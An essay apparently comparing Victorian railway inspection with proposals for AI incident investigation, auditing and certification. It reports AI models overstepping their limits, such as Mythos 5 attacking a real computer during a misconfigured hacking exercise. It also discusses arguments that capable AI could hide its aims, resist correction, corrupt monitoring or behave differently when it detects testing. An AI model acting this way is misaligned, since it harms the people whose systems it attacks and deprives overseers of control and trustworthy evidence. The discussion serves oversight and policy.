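In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete with 50% reliability doubles about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it. If that pace continues, task length will grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) over *t* months.

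Hutchinson's report on Armagh took 26 days, or about 0.85 months. That is nearly a quarter of a doubling, which gives growth of about 1.2 times. This table applies the same calculation to longer delays:

| Delay | Length | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| From the Armagh accident to Hutchinson's report | 26 days | 1.2 times |
| METR's initial period for investigating Anthropic's incidents | 8 weeks | 1.4 times |
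| From the false murder tip to Anthropic telling the police | 81 days | 1.7 times |
| A one-year inquiry | 12 months | 10 times |
| From the Talerddig collision to RAIB's report | 20 months | 47 times |

The best public models can now do some tasks that take a person up to 27 hours. By the end of a one-year inquiry, the figure would be about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. An investigator who began by studying a model that could do a few days of programming might therefore report to an industry using models that could run a project.

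The calculation is only a rough guide. The pace may change, and a model's danger doesn't rise in proportion to the length of the tasks it can do. A report can also remain useful after the model it covers is out of date. Anthropic's findings about Mythos 5 helped it test Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5, in which the same fault still occurred, but less often.

Even so, this is a serious difference from the Victorian railways, whose remedies seldom went out of date. A remedy that an AI developer delayed by even two years might no longer suit the models in use.

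Detecting an incident can take longer than repairing its cause. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026 and went unnoticed until August, long enough for the length of tasks AI can complete to grow nearly fourfold. The company then published a detailed analysis within weeks. Developers could probably save more time by searching their records promptly than by speeding up investigations.

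### Will the failures stay survivable?

After every railway accident, people were still able to investigate and try again. One of the main disagreements in AI safety is whether this will also be true of AI accidents.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect that AI will mostly fail in ways society can survive. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy because organisations had to change how they worked. They expect people to be slowest to trust AI where mistakes would do the most harm. If a system badly misreads its instructions, people should therefore discover the fault in minor work, long before they put the system in charge of something important.

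Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's abilities from its power. An extremely capable model may still be able to do only what its access allows. People can limit that access, monitor what the model does and build in ways to stop it, as engineers do with other dangerous machinery. They prefer policies that make society more resilient to many kinds of failure over attempts to prevent one catastrophe they consider speculative.

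Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that there would be no chance to learn from the first great failure. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a model behaves well in training, rather than writing in its aims directly, and do not know what aims it has acquired. Yudkowsky and Soares think these aims would almost certainly differ from what the developers wanted, and that an AI much more capable than people would have reason to resist correction.

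Yudkowsky and Soares argue that smaller accidents are poor preparation for an AI strong enough to overpower its engineers. Engineers can safely test their methods only on weaker systems, but the methods must then work at the first attempt on a strong one. The two compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs.

The incidents of 2026 give Narayanan and Kapoor some support. PyPI removed the malicious package within an hour, and the systems that installed it seem to have been designed to detect malicious packages. Anthropic found no sign that its models coordinated with one another, hid what they had done or pursued goals beyond the exercise. When Mythos 5 had unmistakable evidence that its target was real, it mostly stopped. Kutasov and colleagues judged in May that models were not yet capable enough for failures such as blackmail to pose catastrophic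 risks.

But the same incidents weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's assumption that people will extend an AI's access gradually, as it proves reliable. Mythos 5 had access to the open internet during an attack exercise because of a configuration mistake, not because anyone had decided it was reliable enough, and Anthropic's checks before release had not shown that it would behave so badly. The difficulty of recognising a false repair also strengthens Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because a method that seems to work on today's models might fail on stronger ones.

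Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also requires that a future system acquire harmful aims, be able to overpower people and get past whatever defences exist by then, including other AI systems. If a model attacks the wrong computer while trying to finish an exercise, that does not show it is seeking power. They can answer that a more capable system might hide such aims, but their prediction would then be hard to test before it is too late.

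evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an article adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, takes a position between the two. Its author thought that most current models were pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones.

A run of small accidents can't settle the dispute, because both sides would expect one. Better evidence would be whether faults become rarer as models become more capable, and whether people can still detect those that remain. The evidence on frequency is mildly encouraging, since Anthropic found that biased reasoning had generally declined in its released models and was lowest in Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. The evidence on detection is worse, because the written reasoning that investigators rely on is becoming less complete.

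## What would a railway-style inspectorate for AI do?

A railway-style inspectorate for AI would investigate serious incidents using the developer's own records, publish its findings, and turn the lessons into requirements for every developer. It would also collect figures on the safeguards companies actually use. Approval before release would be harder to copy from the railways, because developers keep changing a model after an inspector has seen it. Proposals exist for most of these jobs, though their supporters usually want to divide the work among several bodies.

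### Approval before release

From 1842 the Board of Trade could keep a passenger line shut until an inspector was satisfied with it. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed something similar for AI, an American standards body modelled on FINRA, through which the brokerage industry polices itself under a government regulator. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit each new model up to 30 days before release. The body would test it for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Taking part would be voluntary until the process had proved itself, then a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Within days, the White House was reportedly reviewing a similar plan.

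Thirty days is not long. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe four levels of audit by outside experts with access to a company's private information. They stress that the costs are very uncertain:

| Level of assurance | Time needed | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, from the outside, and a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practice that differs from the paperwork; any concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
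| 2. Moderate | Months | Some of the models' inner workings, samples of training logs, past incidents, staff in several departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years | All models and training data, with continuous monitoring and authority to look anywhere | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
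| 4. Very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, the hardware itself and sites at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

A 30-day review could reach only level 1, the lowest, at which auditors take most of the company's statements on trust. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an audit that might conclude that, in three weeks, the auditors found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This is useful, but like Hutchinson's test of the Tay Bridge, it covers only the dangers that could be tested at the time. The paper recommends level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 soon for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

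Many of the incidents of 2026 happened during tests and internal use, so approval at release would also have come too late for them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups asked senators for compulsory independent audits and more examination of models before companies use them internally or sell them.

The Victorians' main objection to official approval was that it would shift responsibility from the company to the state. American nuclear power shows that a company can need official permission and still be liable. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) says that nuclear operators are responsible even for harm caused by outsiders if the operator's security was inadequate. But a 1957 law caps the industry's liability at the insurance available to it. Kierans and colleagues think a similar cap could encourage AI developers to accept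 federal certification. This is risky, because a cap weakens a company's reason to prevent the most damaging accidents. It would be safer to approve models without limiting liability, and to state in law that approval is no defence if a model causes harm.

Developers might also move abroad, though they would gain little under Hassabis's plan because they would still need approval to sell to American customers. But the plan would not stop a company from using a dangerous model privately in another country, or people elsewhere from publishing one for anyone to download. Allied governments would also be reluctant to let an American body funded by industry set international standards, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article.

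### Requirements that grow with each inquiry

By the 1870s the Board of Trade would not approve a new passenger line without interlocking, which its inspectors had learned to value from accidents. An AI inspectorate could likewise add requirements as it learned from incidents. After the incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, for example, it might have required every developer to have someone outside the test team confirm that a hacking exercise is cut off from the internet. GovAI recommends that governments specify what data developers must keep, make them plan repairs after an incident, check that the repairs are done, and ensure that other companies hear the lessons.

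American steamboats show why such requirements need to be specific. In 1838 Congress told inspectors to certify that boats were sound but did not define "sound". Local judges appointed the inspectors, and standards varied from place to place. Congress added detailed rules for boilers in 1852, but enforcement remained uneven. In 1865 the *Sultana*, badly overcrowded and with a poorly repaired boiler, exploded on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,700 people. Congress created a single national inspection service in 1871, with powers to make rules and investigate accidents.

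But specific rules can go out of date. Britain's red-flag law of 1865 was written for heavy steam engines, yet its limit of four miles an hour on country roads still applied to light motor cars in the 1890s. One answer is to require a result instead of a particular device, as Parliament did in 1889 when it listed what a brake must do. The inspectorate would also need power to change its requirements without waiting for a new law. The Board of Trade could do this for new lines, but on lines already open the 1889 Act limited it to three remedies.

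But some results are hard to measure. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and a certificate based on a single point in time fails when the system keeps changing. An inspectorate could therefore begin with safeguards it can check directly, such as whether a test network is isolated and whether a monitor blocks a forbidden command. A rule that a model must be honest wouldn't be useful yet, because nobody could reliably tell whether a model met it.

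People disagree about who should set the requirements. ARI and its allies want the government to do it. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator controlled by the White House. A Council on Foreign Relations proposal would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but keep their money out of decisions about what counts as safe. It cites the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the firms whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

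*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) is more hopeful about industry bodies. It finds that such bodies have been key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power, and argues that they can use companies' expertise. American nuclear operators, for instance, founded an institute in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, to set standards and inspect its members' plants. But those operators also faced a government regulator that could shut them down.

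Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other AI companies have agreed to share information about security flaws, threats and dangerous abilities through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes that it is unclear how the companies use this agreement. An industry body could suggest good requirements, but it shouldn't make the final decision on them, because its members would have to pay for each new requirement.

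### An investigator separate from the regulator

*From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers* (Macrae, 2021) contrasts two ways to respond when AI goes wrong. In the film *Blade Runner*, specialists secretly hunt down and destroy rogue machines. "Tin kickers" are air accident investigators, who pick through wreckage to find out what happened. They examine the whole system instead of one faulty part, and do not assign blame. They ask why a strange decision might have made sense at the time, and they involve everyone concerned but keep control of the findings.

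Macrae's comparison fits the incidents of 2026. A company may have to withdraw a model that attacks real computers, but if it does nothing else, it will test the next model in the same poorly isolated environment.

Macrae also shows how weak an investigator can be without support. Tesla did not acknowledge the federal investigators' recommendations after a fatal crash in 2016. After one of its self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Uber promised a safety management system for its test vehicles within five years. An AI investigator would therefore need a regulator to follow up its recommendations, as ORR does for Britain's rail accident investigators.

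In the United States, members of both parties have proposed a review board that might do some of this work (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, wants to place independent reviewers inside AI companies right away, while a commission works out the government's longer-term role. A reviewer on the premises could hear of an incident within hours. But after years beside the same staff, the reviewer may come to see problems their way, as Esbester thinks happened to railway inspectors.

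GovAI wants independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use. Investigators would need the right to secure a developer's records before anyone deletes them, interview staff and rerun the model, as well as time to compare cases. Sidhu and colleagues warn that collecting reports does not reduce risk by itself, and that the analysis of AI incidents is still at an early stage.

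All of this requires experts, and most of them work for AI companies. The Board of Trade could recruit from the Royal Engineers, but AI has no similar corps. Many specialists also own shares in AI companies that they can't easily sell. Brundage and colleagues suggest that people who have recently left a developer could do narrow technical jobs on an audit but not lead it. Lead auditors would hold no shares in the company, and anyone moving between auditors and developers would have to wait before starting the new job. An inspectorate would probably still be short of staff at first, which is a good reason to start with investigation. A small team can investigate a few serious incidents a year more thoroughly than it can approve every new model.

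### Should reporting protect a company from liability?

Aviation authorities get people to report mistakes partly by not punishing those who do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a confidential American scheme that NASA runs for the aviation regulator, so reports go to an agency that doesn't police the people who send them. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites a European regulation that makes some aviation reports compulsory, requires authorities to remove identifying details, and protects the people who report. The paper suggests a similar approach for the EU's AI Act.

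Others would extend protection to companies. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) raises the possibility of liability protection, or "good faith" credits with the regulator, for firms that disclose near misses. GovAI recommends trying legal protections for early and candid reports. Kierans and colleagues, by contrast, want developers to document their work thoroughly, partly so that courts can establish who is responsible when something goes wrong.

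These aims conflict less than they seem to, because protecting an engineer who admits a mistake is different from protecting the company that employs them. Governments could forbid retaliation against the engineer and keep the company's report out of court, as Parliament did with accident returns in 1842, and still let an injured person sue. A near miss leaves no victim to compensate, so regulators could safely offer more protection, as long as the company fixes the problem.

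### Returns on safeguards in use

After 1873, railway companies had to publish how much of their network had the block system, even though they could refuse to install it. AI developers could face a similar duty before anyone agrees on which safeguards to require. They might report what share of agents' actions a monitor checks before they take effect, how many test environments an outsider has confirmed are isolated, and how long the company took to discover each incident. These figures would let outsiders see which companies were falling behind.

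*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) already rates national AI policies partly on whether companies report what they have actually done. A country can reach the top tier for disclosure only if it has this implementation reporting, guidance and supervision as well as disclosure rules. The study separately considers whether countries' reporting systems cover near misses.

Companies could make their figures look better than their practice, as Channing accused the railways of doing with their block-system returns, so auditors would have to check a sample. In a level 2 audit, they would repeat some of the company's tests, read the records of release decisions, and confirm that the model they had examined was the one customers were using.

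American lawmakers are considering the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would require the largest AI companies to have independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports parts of the bill. How the audits are designed will matter as much as whether they are required, because an auditor who needs a client's repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want other ways of paying auditors, and a body that can withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation.

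### What could "earned trust" mean for AI?

A system's good record is strong evidence only if the system stays much the same. Suppose a model completes *n* separate tasks without a serious failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After a million such tasks, we could therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was below about three in a million.

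AI can build up this evidence much faster than a railway, because a popular model may complete a million tasks in a short time. But the calculation assumes that the model is unchanged, that future tasks resemble past ones, and that somebody would have noticed a failure. The first assumption no longer holds when a new model is released, nor does the second if customers give it new kinds of work. The third is doubtful too, since one of Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for seven months.

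A railway company's safety record on one line was a fairly good guide to how its next line would perform, because the new line usually had the same kinds of engines, signals and rules, and its trains could go wrong in familiar ways. The inference failed when a company built something unusual, such as the Tay Bridge. Frontier models are unusual by design, because developers build each one to do things its predecessor couldn't. A model that has never broken into a computer may have lacked the skill, and its successor may have it. A clean test record is also weaker evidence if the new model is better at recognising when it is being tested.

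Past failures are a better guide to new AI models than past successes. Anthropic learned from the Mythos 5 incident what to look for in its newer models, which it would not have learned from an old model's clean record.

One model's record may not represent the whole company. Brundage and colleagues describe "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a well-behaved public product and misses a riskier internal model with wider permissions. They also describe "configuration drift", in which the model stays the same but the company gives it a new tool or loosens a filter.

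The company's habits are more likely to last from one model to the next. It may consistently find its own incidents quickly, or consistently isolate its tests. A workable rule would therefore judge the developer and the model separately:

| | The developer | One version of a model |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** | It finds and reports incidents promptly and finishes repairs, and auditors confirm this | It has a clean record in real use, with monitoring good enough to have caught a failure |
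| **Freedom earned** | Fewer routine inspections and faster review of small updates | Wider access or less human checking, one step at a time |
| **What withdraws it** | Hiding an incident, refusing access or repeating a failure it had promised to fix | New training, new tools, weaker safeguards or a serious incident |

The left-hand column works much like ORR's maturity grades for railway companies. The right-hand column follows a proposal by Brundage and colleagues that each certificate should state the model version, safety settings and type of use it covers, and should be downgraded automatically if any of these changes materially. They admit that there is no agreed threshold for a material change. It would be sensible to treat any retraining or new tool as material at first, then relax this rule if reviews of small changes kept finding no problems.

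The rule also must not punish honesty, because a company that searches hard for near misses will report more of them than one that doesn't look. Regulators should count prompt disclosure in a company's favour and judge the company mainly on what it does after disclosing. Even a company with a good record should have to report incidents and admit investigators, since regulators would otherwise have no reliable way to learn that they were wrong to trust it.

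Sometimes a government may need to act faster than a certificate review allows. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, describes a bill that would let the US government shut down or restrict risky models. The Department of Homeland Security could give the order in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). This could work for a model on its developer's own servers, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. A developer should therefore need much stronger evidence of safety to publish a model's weights than to offer the same model as an online service.
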